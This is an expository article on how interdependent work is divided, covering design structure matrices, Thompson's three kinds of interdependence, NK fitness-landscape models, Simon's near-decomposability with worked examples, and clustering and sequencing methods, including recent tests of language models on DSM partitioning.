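# Dividing interdependent work: near-decomposability, modularity and mirroring

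## Tasks, dependencies and partitions

People divide work that is too large for any one of them. A carmaker gives the engine and the brakes to different departments, a software company gives each team part of a program, and a system built on language models may give each agent part of a job. Dividing the work saves time and lets specialists do what they do best, but a decision about one piece often changes the right decision about another. Researchers in management, engineering and computer science have therefore studied where to divide the work, what people can achieve while working on the pieces separately, and whether organizations come to resemble the things they make. Much of this research goes back to Herbert Simon's 1962 argument that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within groups of parts and weak between the groups.

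Intel's Itanium processor is a well-known case of a division that went badly. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) opens with a journalist's account of the project, which occupied as many as 500 engineers, chip architects and programmers. The team broke into groups, and each group designed one piece without knowing how the pieces would fit. When a manager first put the pieces together, in mid-1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. A new production process solved that problem but delayed the project by a few months. The engineers then made small changes to speed up the slowest signals, but many of these changes upset the timing of signals elsewhere, so a change in one piece could force several hundred other people to redo their work. The account shows that a change that looks local can affect other parts of a design, though it does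 not prove that some other division would have gone better.

### Mapping the dependencies

A component is one decision or task in a larger piece of work. Component i depends on component j if a change in j may require a change in i, or may alter what i is worth. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007), in *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems*, give an example from car design, where the choice of engine power may affect which brake system is best. The brakes then depend on the engine. Dependencies have a direction, so the engine need not also depend on the brakes.

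Dependencies between tasks exist regardless of who does the work. Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020), in *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*, reviewed 236 articles and several dozen books and found many definitions that confused ties between tasks with ties between people. They prefer a definition that mentions only tasks, under which two tasks are interdependent if performing either one changes the value of performing the other. On this view, a car's brakes depend on its engine even if one engineer designs both. With a second engineer, two people have to discuss what one could have settled alone.

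A design structure matrix (DSM) is a square table of dependencies. Each component has a row and a column, in the same order, and a mark in row i, column j means that i depends on j. A component's row therefore shows everything that can affect it, and its column shows everything it can affect. Simulation papers often call this table an influence matrix or an interaction matrix. Some engineers draw it the other way round, with a component's inputs in its column. *Reading a DSM*, a guide on the DSM users' website, traces the inputs-in-rows convention to Steward's early work on DSMs and the opposite one to several older kinds of chart. Both conventions carry the same information, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will get every dependency backwards.

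Real matrices are usually sparse. The published DSMs that Rivkin and Siggelkow collected had between 13 and 111 components, and the average number of others that a component depended on ranged from 1.4 to 6.8. A plain DSM marks trivial and crucial dependencies the same way, while a numerical DSM gives each dependency a number for its strength or importance. In both versions, a dependency that nobody knew about leaves an empty cell, so it looks like independence. The Itanium designers repeatedly encountered such interactions.

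A partition assigns the components to groups, called modules, each handled by one person, team, firm or agent. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who wrote an influential book on modularity in 2000, defined a module more strictly, as a unit whose elements connect strongly with one another and only weakly with elements elsewhere. Ethiraj and Levinthal use the word for any group that a designer has drawn, whether or not it fits the real dependencies, because designers have to guess how many modules there should be and what belongs in each, and the strict definition leaves no word for a wrong guess.

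An interface is what the people working on one module must know or assume about another. On a chip, that might include how much space a neighbouring circuit takes up and when its signals arrive. The fewer dependencies a partition cuts, the less the interfaces have to cover.

### Thompson's three kinds of interdependence

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the organization theorist James D. Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence between whole units, such as branches and plants. In pooled interdependence, the units exchange nothing directly, but each contributes to an organization on which all of them rely, like a company's branches in different towns. In sequential interdependence, one unit's output is another's input, as when one plant makes parts that a second plant assembles. In reciprocal interdependence, each unit's output is an input for the other, as with an airline's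 operations and maintenance departments. Units with sequential interdependence also have pooled interdependence, and units with reciprocal interdependence have all three kinds.

Thompson argued that the three kinds of interdependence take different amounts of effort to coordinate. Standard rules can handle pooled interdependence and schedules can handle sequential interdependence, but reciprocal interdependence calls for mutual adjustment, in which people exchange information and revise their work as they go. He therefore expected organizations that try to act rationally to group reciprocally interdependent positions first. If there were none, they would group sequentially interdependent positions, and if there were none of those either, they would group similar positions so that common rules could cover them (Nickols, 2019, *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*).

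Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, objected that Thompson's scheme ranks kinds of interdependence but does not measure them. It places a reciprocal tie above a pooled one without indicating how far above, so it cannot be used to determine whether three pooled ties amount to more or less than one reciprocal tie. A DSM partly helps, because its marks can be counted. Thompson's kinds also appear in it as patterns. Two units with pooled interdependence have no marks between them; in a sequence, only one unit's rows have marks in the other's columns; in the reciprocal case, both do.

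### A six-task example

Suppose a job consists of six tasks, A to F. Task B depends on A and C, and C depends on B. D depends on A. E depends on D and F, and F depends on E and C. A depends on nothing. That makes eight dependencies:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | | | | | |
| **B** | x | – | x | | | |
| **C** | | x | – | | | |
| **D** | x | | | – | | |
| **E** | | | | x | – | x |
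| **F** | | | x | | x | – |

Row B has marks under A and C, the two tasks that can affect B. Column A has marks beside B and D, the two tasks that A can affect. If people did the tasks in alphabetical order, the two marks above the diagonal would show where a task depends on a later one, since B needs C and E needs F. No other order avoids this problem, because B and C depend on each other, as do E and F. Whichever task in a pair comes first has to rest on a guess about the second. All three of Thompson's kinds occur here. B and C are reciprocal, A and D are sequential, and B and D are pooled, since neither can affect the other even indirectly.

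The marks show only direct dependencies. A change in A may force a change in B, which may force one in C, then in F, then in E. A change in A can therefore reach all five other tasks, by this route and through D, although A's column has only two marks.

If the job is divided between two teams, one doing {A, B, C} and the other {D, E, F}, the partition cuts two of the eight dependencies, D on A and F on C, and keeps each loop within a single team. The relation between the teams is sequential, because the second team needs to know about A and C, while the first needs nothing from the second and could in principle finish before the second begins.

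The partition {A, B, E}, {C, D, F} also gives each team three tasks, but it cuts six dependencies and leaves only two inside a team, B on A and F on C. Both loops now cross the boundary between the teams. Each team needs all three of the other's tasks, so it must know about all of them, and neither team can finish first. The work has not changed, but the relation between the teams has become reciprocal, the kind that takes the most effort to coordinate.

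There are only ten ways to split six tasks into two groups of three, and checking them all by hand confirms that {A, B, C}, {D, E, F} cuts the fewest dependencies. A matrix with a hundred rows has far too many partitions to check this way, so designers need other methods.

### The NK model

Counting the dependencies that a partition cuts shows how much two teams would have to tell each other, but not how much worse the result would be if they didn't. To study that, researchers need a task for which they know the value of every possible outcome. Most have used the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed to study the evolution of interacting genes. In the version for organizations, decisions replace genes and performance replaces fitness.

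The construction starts with N decisions, each with two options, 0 and 1. A complete set of choices, such as 011 for three decisions, is a configuration, and there are 2^N of them. The modeller then fixes which decisions affect which. In the original model exactly K others affect each decision; later versions take any influence matrix. Next, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each decision and for each combination of its own setting with the settings of the decisions that affect it. This number is the decision's contribution in that situation. With K others involved there are 2^(K+1) combinations, and so 2^(K+1) numbers for each decision. The value of a configuration is the average of its N contributions:

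V(d) = [C₁(d) + C₂(d) + … + C_N(d)] / N

where each Cᵢ(d) varies only with decision i and the decisions that affect it.

The six-task matrix can serve as an example if each task is a choice between two options, 0 and 1. A depends on no other task, so it needs two random numbers, one for each option. C and D need four each, and B, E and F need eight each. These 34 numbers determine the value of all 64 configurations. Switching C from 0 to 1 replaces the contributions of B, C and F, the tasks with entries in column C (counting the diagonal), and leaves the other three unchanged. A team in charge of A, B and C that looked only at its own tasks would notice the changes in B and C but miss the change in F.

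*Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos* (Kauffman and Johnsen, 1991) gives a complete example small enough to check by hand. It has three decisions, each affected by the other two, so N is 3 and K is 2.

| Configuration | Contribution of decision 1 | Contribution of decision 2 | Contribution of decision 3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
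| 010 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 011 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 111 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

The value of 000, for instance, is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.47. The best configuration is 100, at 0.83. Suppose a firm starts at 001, worth 0.50, and changes one decision at a time, keeping a change only if the value rises. Of the three configurations within reach, 000 and 101 are worse and 011 is better, so the firm moves to 011. From there the only improvement is 111, worth 0.70. The firm stops at 111 because the configurations it can move to, 011, 101 and 110, are worth only 0.53, 0.40 and 0.63.

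A firm at 111 has reached a local peak, a configuration that changing any single decision would not improve. To get to 100, it would have to change decisions 2 and 3 together. Changing only decision 2 lowers the value to 0.40, and changing only decision 3 lowers it to 0.63, so a firm that tests one change at a time has no reason to make either. If the firm always takes the largest improvement available, five of the eight starting points lead to 100 and the other three lead to 111.

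More dependencies generally mean more local peaks. When K is 0, each decision has one setting that is better whatever the others are, so changing decisions one by one always leads to the single peak. When every decision affects every other, as in the table, a single change replaces all the contributions at once, so a configuration's value is independent of its neighbours' values. A configuration and its N neighbours are then N + 1 independent draws, each equally likely to be the highest. The chance that a given configuration is a local peak is therefore 1/(N + 1), and the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1). For three decisions that is two, which is also the number in the table. For twelve it is about 315, and Rivkin and Siggelkow counted 315.1 on average in their simulations. Kauffman and Johnsen show that the peaks also get lower as N grows with every decision affecting every other.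 The typical local peak falls towards 0.5, the average of all configurations, because settings that suit one decision increasingly reduce the contributions of others.

The model is useful for comparing structures under controlled conditions. A simulation can keep the number of dependencies in a company's work constant, rearrange them, and run the company again from the same starting point, which is impossible with a real company. Rivkin and Siggelkow keep the number of marks in the matrix fixed and move them around. Ethiraj and Levinthal keep the true structure fixed and vary how many modules the designers think it has, repeating each experiment 100 times with new random numbers so that the averages do not depend on a single draw. According to Wibbens and Kretschmer (2026), in *The Five Essentials of a Modeling Paper*, formal models are valuable in management research because they offer precision,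 logical consistency and conclusions that are not obvious in advance.

In an NK model, the contributions are random because the modeller does not know how the real ones behave. Every decision has just two options and counts equally towards the total. The model is therefore not meant to describe any real firm, and a gap of 0.05 between two structures is not a forecast of anyone's profits. Modellers can take some of their inputs from real projects. Rivkin and Siggelkow used the published matrices of a car's brake system and of a cartridge project at Kodak, but only the pattern of marks came from the engineers. The computer drew the values at random, fifty times for each matrix.

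## Near-decomposability and why it saves work

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) gave two arguments about why complex systems so often consist of groups within groups. The first is that complex systems form much faster if their parts can first join into stable pieces. The second is that, once a system has formed, weak ties between its groups let each group behave for a while almost as if the others were not there. The two arguments rest on different assumptions, and either could hold without the other.

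### The watchmakers

Simon presented the first argument as a parable. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. Hora prospers, but Tempus loses his shop because an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer, and he has to start again. Hora builds pieces of ten parts that hold together, joins ten of these into a larger piece, and joins ten of the larger pieces into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the piece he is assembling.

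Suppose the phone rings with probability p = 0.01 each time a watchmaker adds a part, and let q = 0.99 be the probability that it doesn't. Let Eₙ be the expected number of steps needed to finish a piece with n parts. The watchmaker first has to put n − 1 parts together, which takes Eₙ₋₁ steps on average, and then tries one more step. If the phone rings during that step, the whole job begins again:

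Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + pEₙ

Since a piece with no parts takes no steps, this works out as

Eₙ = (1 − qⁿ) / (pqⁿ)

For Tempus, n is 1,000 and a watch takes about 2.3 million steps. For Hora, n is 10 and each piece takes about 10.57 steps. He makes 111 pieces per watch (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), so he needs about 1,170 steps and is nearly 2,000 times as fast as Tempus.

Simon himself calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. He multiplied three ratios: Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for every one of Tempus's, Tempus loses 20 times as much work per interruption (100 parts against 5), and Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. In *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of teaching notes for an MIT computer systems course, Saltzer (1996) credits Nancy Lynch with spotting an error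 in the calculation and Tom Leighton with the correct method. Simon used the five parts Hora loses when he is interrupted, but nine out of ten of Hora's attempts succeed and take all ten steps. His average attempt therefore takes about 9.6 steps, which makes Simon's ratio roughly twice what it should be.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With p = 0.001, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,116, so Tempus takes only about half as long again. The advantage also depends on unfinished work falling apart completely. If a call undid only the part being added, then with p = 0.01 Tempus would be slightly faster, needing about 1,010 steps to Hora's 1,121, because Hora has to join his pieces as well as make them. Finally, Hora's pieces have to hold together by themselves. Simon gave Hora a design with that property, but finding one may take most of the effort.

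Simon applied the same reasoning to problem solving, using the example of a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 attempts on average. In NK terms, the faulty safe has K = 0. A partial result that the solver can recognize as progress serves the same purpose as Hora's stable piece.

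Simon also applied the argument to evolution. If stable forms exist at every level and each consists of about s smaller ones, the time to assemble a system of n elements should grow only with the number of levels, log n to the base s. This requires many pieces to form at once, as molecules do, whereas Hora works alone and has to make all 111 assemblies in turn. Simon did not take the numbers literally and called the assumptions not particularly realistic. He concluded that, among possible complex forms, hierarchies are the ones that have had time to evolve.

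The parable is about one worker interrupted by phone calls, so it gives no direct reason to divide work among several people. Saltzer makes this point with the names of computers on the internet. Names such as ginger.lcs.mit.edu are hierarchical even though an interruption can't make them fall apart. The hierarchy allows delegation. A central office assigns "edu", someone there assigns "mit", and a person at MIT can pick "ginger" without asking anyone else whether the full name is already in use. This kind of delegation works because decisions in one branch hardly affect those in another, which is the subject of Simon's other argument.

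### Strong blocks and weak links

Simon called a system decomposable if its groups do not interact at all, and nearly decomposable if they interact weakly but not negligibly. In a thin gas, the forces between molecules are so much weaker than those inside each molecule that physicists can often treat the molecules as independent. As the gas gets denser, the forces between molecules begin to matter, and the gas becomes nearly decomposable. A numerical DSM of a decomposable system has only zeros outside the blocks on its diagonal, while in a nearly decomposable system those entries are small but not all zero.

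The mathematics comes from Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. They studied variables that change over time according to fixed linear rules, with a matrix of the form

A = A* + εC

where A* contains only the strong blocks, C contains the links between blocks, and ε is a small number. They showed that such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with one aggregate system that has a single variable for each block. Simon summed up the consequences in two statements. In the short run, each block behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, a block depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

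Simon's illustration was a building with rooms and cubicles exchanging heat, and a version with four rooms is small enough to calculate. No heat escapes from the building. Rooms 1 and 2 share a thin wall, as do rooms 3 and 4, and a thick wall separates room 2 from room 3. The entries give the rate of exchange, in degrees per hour for each degree of difference:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
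|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Room 1** | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Room 2** | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| **Room 3** | 0 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| **Room 4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

If room 1 is one degree warmer than room 2, room 1 cools by one degree per hour and room 2 warms equally fast, so the difference between them shrinks by two degrees per hour. Heat crosses the thick wall a hundred times more slowly, and each pair shares its gain or loss between two rooms, so a one-degree difference between the pairs' averages shrinks by only about 0.01 degrees per hour. Differences within a pair halve every 21 minutes, about 200 times faster than the difference between pairs, which takes about 70 hours to halve.

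If the rooms start at 30, 20, 10 and 20 degrees, their temperatures develop like this:

| Time | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 hours | 24.9 | 24.8 | 15.2 | 15.1 |
| 70 hours | 22.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 300 hours | 20.3 | 20.3 | 19.7 | 19.7 |

If the thick wall were a perfect insulator, the pairs would settle at 25 and 15 degrees. Someone who ignored the heat passing through it would be wrong by less than 0.2 degrees after three hours and by almost five degrees after 300 hours. But by then the two rooms in each pair have almost the same temperature, so one thermometer per pair is enough, and a single equation for the difference between the pairs predicts the rest.

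*Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (Yu, Delvenne and colleagues, 2020) restates the theorem for a system that moves at random between states with fixed probabilities. For any error one is willing to accept, there is a coupling between blocks weak enough, and a time T, such that two approximations stay within that error. Up to T, one can calculate each block's path while ignoring the other blocks. At all times, one can calculate the blocks' totals from a small system with one variable per block, and after T one can recover the details from the totals, because the states inside a block keep nearly constant proportions. How weak the coupling must be depends on what is inside the blocks, so no single limit works for all systems.

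Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related the error to the strongest coupling between blocks and to properties of the blocks themselves, including how strongly the elements within each are coupled. If rooms 1 and 2 also had a thick wall between them, for example, heat from the other pair would reach them before they settled to a common temperature, and one thermometer would not do for both. Meyer and Wessell (2010), in *Stochastic Data Clustering*, compare a measure of coupling across different ways of splitting the same matrix, and likewise set no fixed value below which a matrix counts as nearly uncoupled. Their method uses the theorem in reverse. To find unknown blocks, it lets a system evolve and looks for elements that reach nearly equal values together.

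The theorem suggests that weakly connected teams on a project could settle their internal questions alone for a while, then exchange summaries instead of every detail. Simon thought departments in an organization worked much like the rooms in his building, since most people deal regularly with only a few others. But design decisions do not follow fixed linear equations, so the theorem does not prove that teams can work this way. Researchers who study search have therefore had to define near-decomposition separately.

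### Is nature nearly decomposable?

Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems are an extremely small share of all conceivable systems, but claimed that they are common in the world. He also allowed for exceptions. In an economy, most goods depend strongly on only a few others, but household consumption has strong links to most industries and does not fit into any one block.

All multicelled organisms appear to consist of components within components, with much more interaction inside a component than between components. To explain this structure, *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (Simon, 2002) argues that under mutation, crossover (the mixing of two parents' genes) and natural selection, organisms built this way gain fitness much faster than others and so reproduce faster. The reason may be the same as with the clicking safe. If a change to one organ barely affects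 the rest, selection can act on that change separately, whereas in a tightly connected body an improvement in one place may do damage in several others.

This explanation needs more than the 1961 theorem. In *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, Shpak, Stadler and colleagues examined when evolution has the theorem's fast and slow phases. They found that a wide range of fitness landscapes meet the condition for these phases, at least trivially, if genes change by single mutations and the mutation rate is low. The condition is hard to meet when parents' genes recombine. This result does not refute Simon, because it concerns how populations change and not how bodies are organized, but it means that he could not simply apply the theorem to evolution with recombination.

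Hierarchy's advantage in speed does not make it necessary, either. Stuart Kauffman, whose NK model the previous section described, also modeled networks in which genes switch one another on and off. These networks can settle into stable patterns without being assembled from separate blocks, and so provide the stable intermediate stages that Simon's argument requires. If real organisms evolved in a similar way, they could be complex without being decomposable. The watchmaker argument still gives a reason to expect many hierarchies, but it does not rule out the alternatives. It applies even less to things that people design in one go. Saltzer notes that the World Wide Web began without a hierarchy and that Yahoo's directory later imposed some.

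People may also see hierarchies because hierarchies are what they can understand. Simon himself suggested that complex systems without a hierarchy might largely escape observation, because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than people can manage. He considered evolution at least half the explanation and left the rest open. Saltzer gives the example of meteorologists, who model the weather as a hierarchy because that makes the calculations manageable, not because the weather is built that way.

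One can test whether the blocks in a particular system are real, though. Yu and colleagues simulated a standard test model of a power network, made of three identical smaller networks joined by a few extra links. When they replaced one of the three with a single variable, the rest of the network behaved almost as before. Replacing an arbitrary group of nodes in the same way gave badly wrong results. If the blocks existed only in the description, the choice of blocks should not have mattered so much. The researchers also found that a strict partition can be artificial. In a network of word associations, "nature" belonged to five overlapping groups, and some words belonged to none.

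Other critics accept that weak links are common but doubt that their effects stay small. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, called Simon's assumption a little optimistic, because links that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. Suppose an alarm in room 3 sounds at 16 degrees. With a perfect wall in the middle of the building, room 3 would never get above 15 degrees and the alarm would stay silent. The weak link transfers very little heat, but enough to set off the alarm after about 22 hours. Chip designers face similar thresholds, because a signal that arrives slightly late can make a whole circuit fail.

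Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow into large ones, are a harder case. Simon added a discussion of chaos to the 1996 edition of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* but kept his view of near-decomposability, according to *Simon on complexity*, a blog post about that edition. Fisher (1963) partly answers the objection in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, which proves similar long-run results for one class of nonlinear economic models. The power network is another partial answer because it was nonlinear too, although its blocks came from an approximation that holds only for small departures from its normal, synchronized state. Near-decomposability can therefore survive some nonlinearity, but no general theorem guarantees that it will. Ignoring weak links is riskiest in systems that have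 thresholds or amplify small differences.

Even in a linear system, a weak link can matter a great deal after enough time. The physicist W. M. Elsasser argued in 1958 that the fine structure of molecules would eventually influence a living cell at every level. Simon replied that the details that control slow development can be separated from those that control fast metabolism. The example of the four rooms partly supports both men. The weak link eventually changes every temperature, as Elsasser would expect, but it does so through the average temperature of each pair, so the simple description still holds.

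How long it takes for a weak link to matter depends on the system. In the building, a link ten times weaker takes about ten times as long to have the same effect. Lu and Stachurski (2026), in *Rare States and Long-Run Pricing*, analysed a case in which the delay grows much more slowly. Their economy rarely enters a disaster, such as a depression, and eventually recovers. Ignoring disasters altogether barely changes the price of a payment due soon. But the part of the price associated with disasters, though it starts out tiny, can have a higher growth rate than the rest. If ε measures the strength of the rare links, that part starts with a weight proportional to εᵈ, where d measures how rare the connecting paths are, and its growth rate exceeds that of the rest by Δ. For small ε, it catches up after a time of roughly

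t ≈ (d/Δ) log(1/ε)

Making the link ten times weaker therefore adds a fixed delay rather than multiplying the wait by ten. In Lu and Stachurski's illustration, the part associated with disasters makes up about 95% of today's price of a fixed payment due in 25 years, even though the economy starts in normal times.

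## How to draw a partition from a dependency map

Unlike Simon's building, a matrix of a hundred tasks has no visible walls between its blocks, so engineers need methods to find where each block begins and ends. They use sequencing to decide when to do each task, and clustering to decide which tasks one team should handle together. They can also redesign the work so that it has fewer dependencies.

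### Sequencing and tearing

Steward pointed out in *The design structure system* (1981) that ordinary planning methods, such as the critical path method, do not handle design tasks that depend on one another in a circle. For these tasks, a planner has to decide where to use an estimate and how to revise it later.

To find the loops, the planner lists every task that each task can affect, directly or through a chain. (Propagation cost, a measure of how far changes can spread through software, uses the same lists.) Two tasks belong to the same loop if each can affect the other. In the six-task example from the first section, B can affect C, E and F, and C can affect B, E and F, so B and C form a loop. E and F form another. Nothing affects A, and neither E nor F can affect D, so A and D stand alone. Mathematicians call these groups strongly connected components.

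The planner then treats each loop as a single task and places every task after the ones it depends on. A comes first because it depends on nothing. The loop {B, C} and task D need only A, so they can follow in either order or at the same time. The loop {E, F} needs both and comes last. One valid sequence is A, {B, C}, D, {E, F}. The original matrix already listed the tasks in this order, so its only two marks above the diagonal lie inside the loops. DSM users often call this procedure partitioning, as the *Design Structure Matrices Tutorial* does, although it only orders the tasks and doesn't assign them to anyone.

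Sequencing also works for computer programs that use one another's outputs. *Coordinating integration of multidisciplinary design analysis and optimisation codes* (2026) applies DSMs to the linked programs that engineers use to design fusion reactors, and describes this as the first known analysis of its kind.

Inside a loop, someone has to start with a guess. *Tearing a DSM*, a guide on the DSM users' website, defines tears as the marks that a planner would have to remove to leave none above the diagonal. Each tear represents an assumption. The team responsible for B and C could assume a result for C, do B, then do C and check the assumption, or it could assume a result for B and start with C. The guide recommends making as few tears as possible and keeping them inside the smallest blocks, because people repeat an inner loop more often than the larger loop around it. It offers these as rules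 of thumb because, it says, no optimal method is known. However, two guesses that are probably right may cause less trouble than one that is probably wrong.

### How much rework a loop causes

A plain DSM shows that B and C form a loop but not how much extra work the loop will cause. Robert Smith and Steven Eppinger's work transformation matrix, published in 1997, estimates this by replacing each mark with a number. The entry in row i, column j is the amount of rework on task i that one unit of work on task j creates. In their model, people do all the tasks at once, then do the rework that results, then the further rework that this causes, and so on. If u lists the initial work on each task and A is the matrix, the rounds add up to

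u + Au + A²u + A³u + … = (I − A)⁻¹u

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose B and C take one unit of work each. Each unit of work on C creates 0.5 units of rework on B, and each unit of work on B creates 0.4 units on C:

| Round | Work on B | Work on C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
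| All later rounds | 0.035 | 0.03 |
| **Total** | **1.875** | **1.75** |

Together the two tasks take 3.625 units instead of 2. The remaining rework falls to a fifth every two rounds, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The average factor per round is the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45, which is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The rework dies out if that size is below 1. If the 0.5 and 0.4 were both 0.9, the work would take 20 units, and if they were both 1, it would never end.

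We can also use the numbers for tearing, to choose which task to start on a guess. Suppose one person does C first, guessing about B, then does B, and keeps alternating until no rework remains. This takes 2.75 units of work, compared with 2.875 if they start with B and guess about C. Starting with C is better because C depends less on B than B does on C, so a wrong guess about B causes less rework. Taking turns requires less work than doing both tasks at once, but not necessarily less time. If a unit takes a week, two people working at once finish in 1.875 weeks, almost a week sooner than if they took turns.

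The model assumes that a unit of work on one task always creates the same amount of rework on another. In practice, people may create less rework as they learn with each round, or more, as the Itanium engineers did when small late changes forced hundreds of colleagues to redo their work.

### Clustering

Clustering looks for groups with many dependencies inside them and few between them. A program needs a single number to compare partitions, and many studies use a cost function that Ronnie Thebeau proposed in 2001. Jiang and Luo (2026), in *Design Structure Matrix Modularization with Large Language Models*, use it in this form:

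Cost = Σ (inside modules) w × m^ρ + Σ (between modules) w × n^ρ

Here w is the strength of a dependency, m is the size of the module that contains it, n is the number of components in the whole matrix, and ρ is a number the designer chooses. A dependency between modules is penalized as if it were inside a single module containing all n components, so it is penalized more than an equally strong dependency inside a small module.

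All the marks in the six-task example have strength 1. The costs of five partitions are:

| Partition | Marks inside | Marks cut | Cost, ρ = 1 | Cost, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, D}, {B, C}, {E, F} | 5 | 3 | 28 | 128 |
| {A, B, C}, {D, E, F} | 6 | 2 | 30 | 126 |
| {A}, {B, C}, {D}, {E, F} | 4 | 4 | 32 | 160 |
| {A, B, E}, {C, D, F} | 2 | 6 | 42 | 234 |
| All six together | 8 | 0 | 48 | 288 |

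Of all possible partitions, three pairs has the lowest total penalty when ρ = 1, at 28, and two teams of three has the lowest when ρ = 2, at 126. A higher ρ raises the penalty for module size, but it raises the penalty for a cut dependency by more, so here it favours the larger teams. The best partition therefore depends on both the matrix and the designer's choice of ρ, which determines how much talk between teams is worth avoiding.

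Programs usually search for a low-cost partition by moving one component at a time. This search can get stuck, like the firm at a local peak in the NK example. With ρ = 1, no single move improves on {A, B, C}, {D, E, F}. Moving A or D into a module of its own raises the cost least, from 30 to 31. But if A moves out and D then joins it, the cost drops to 28.

Simulated annealing is a search method that can make such detours. It starts from a random partition and proposes random moves. It accepts every move that improves the partition and sometimes accepts one that makes the partition worse, but less and less often as the search goes on. Jiang and Luo ran it 10,000 times on each of their matrices, from different starting points, and kept the best result. Different runs can end in different partitions, so it helps to check how much they agree. *DSM Optimizer*, a current software tool, compares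 four clustering algorithms and measures how stable their results are when the random starting conditions change.

Another cost function, network modularity, comes from the study of social and biological networks. It is the share of dependencies that fall inside modules minus the share expected if the marks were placed at random, with each component keeping the same number of inputs and outputs. The two-team partition has 75% of its marks inside modules against an expected 47%, so it scores 0.28. The three pairs have 62.5% inside against 31%, so they score slightly higher, at 0.31. This measure does not require ρ, but it has no term for the effort of coordinating a large team. *Size constrained K-means clustering for controlled design structure matrix partitioning* (Roh, Etzenbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that aims for balanced modules, which makes sense if the modules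 are to become workloads.

Clustering ignores the direction of dependencies. If every mark in the example pointed the other way, the costs in the table would be the same, but the sequence would reverse, with {E, F} first and A last. Clustering can also put A and D together because one depends on the other, while sequencing separates them because they do not form a loop. *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization of Design Structure Matrix* (Jiang, Xie and Luo, 2025) describes the usual practice as clustering matrices of components or teams and sequencing matrices of activities or design parameters. A project may need both clusters to form its teams and a sequence to schedule their work.

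### Why the best partition is hard to find

A computer can find the loops in a matrix in time roughly proportional to the number of tasks and marks. Finding the smallest set of tears or the best set of modules is much harder. Six components can be partitioned in 203 ways, 17 in about 83 billion, and 19 in nearly six trillion. Both problems are NP-hard, which means no known method always finds the best answer without taking impractically long on some large matrices. Marengo and Dosi argue that finding the right partition can be harder than solving the problem it is supposed to simplify.

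Language models offer another way to search. Jiang, Xie and Luo asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to put the tasks of four published projects in order. The matrices had 12 to 17 rows. A program counted the marks above the diagonal in each proposed order and showed the model some of its earlier attempts with their scores. OmeGA, a genetic algorithm designed for this problem, first finds the loops and then searches for a good order within each. The averages over ten runs were:

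| Marks above the diagonal | Combat drone | Film cartridge | Heat exchanger | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 20 orders | 6.0 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| OmeGA, 500 orders | 6.3 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| OmeGA, 10,000 orders | 6.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The model needed far fewer attempts, partly because it had the names of the tasks. With only one attempt at the drone project, it left 6.6 marks above the diagonal with the names and 11.9 without them. Many engineering tasks have a natural order, which the model could recognize from the names.

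Names sometimes made clustering worse. Jiang and Luo gave three newer models 30 attempts at each of five matrices. Without names, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the best result from simulated annealing in all ten runs on a helicopter with 19 components. With names, it never did, and the cost function value of its partitions was 3.6% higher on average. Jiang and Luo think the names led it to group parts by function, while the cost function rewards only the pattern of marks. This explanation fits the other two models less well. Names improved GPT-5.2's average on both of the larger matrices, while they improved Qwen 3.5 Plus's average on one and worsened it on the other.

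A partition with a higher cost can still be better for the project, because the cost function measures only how well a partition fits the dependencies marked on the map. For example, a model might group two parts because such parts usually affect each other. If nobody has recorded that dependency, the grouping may raise the cost even if it improves the partition.

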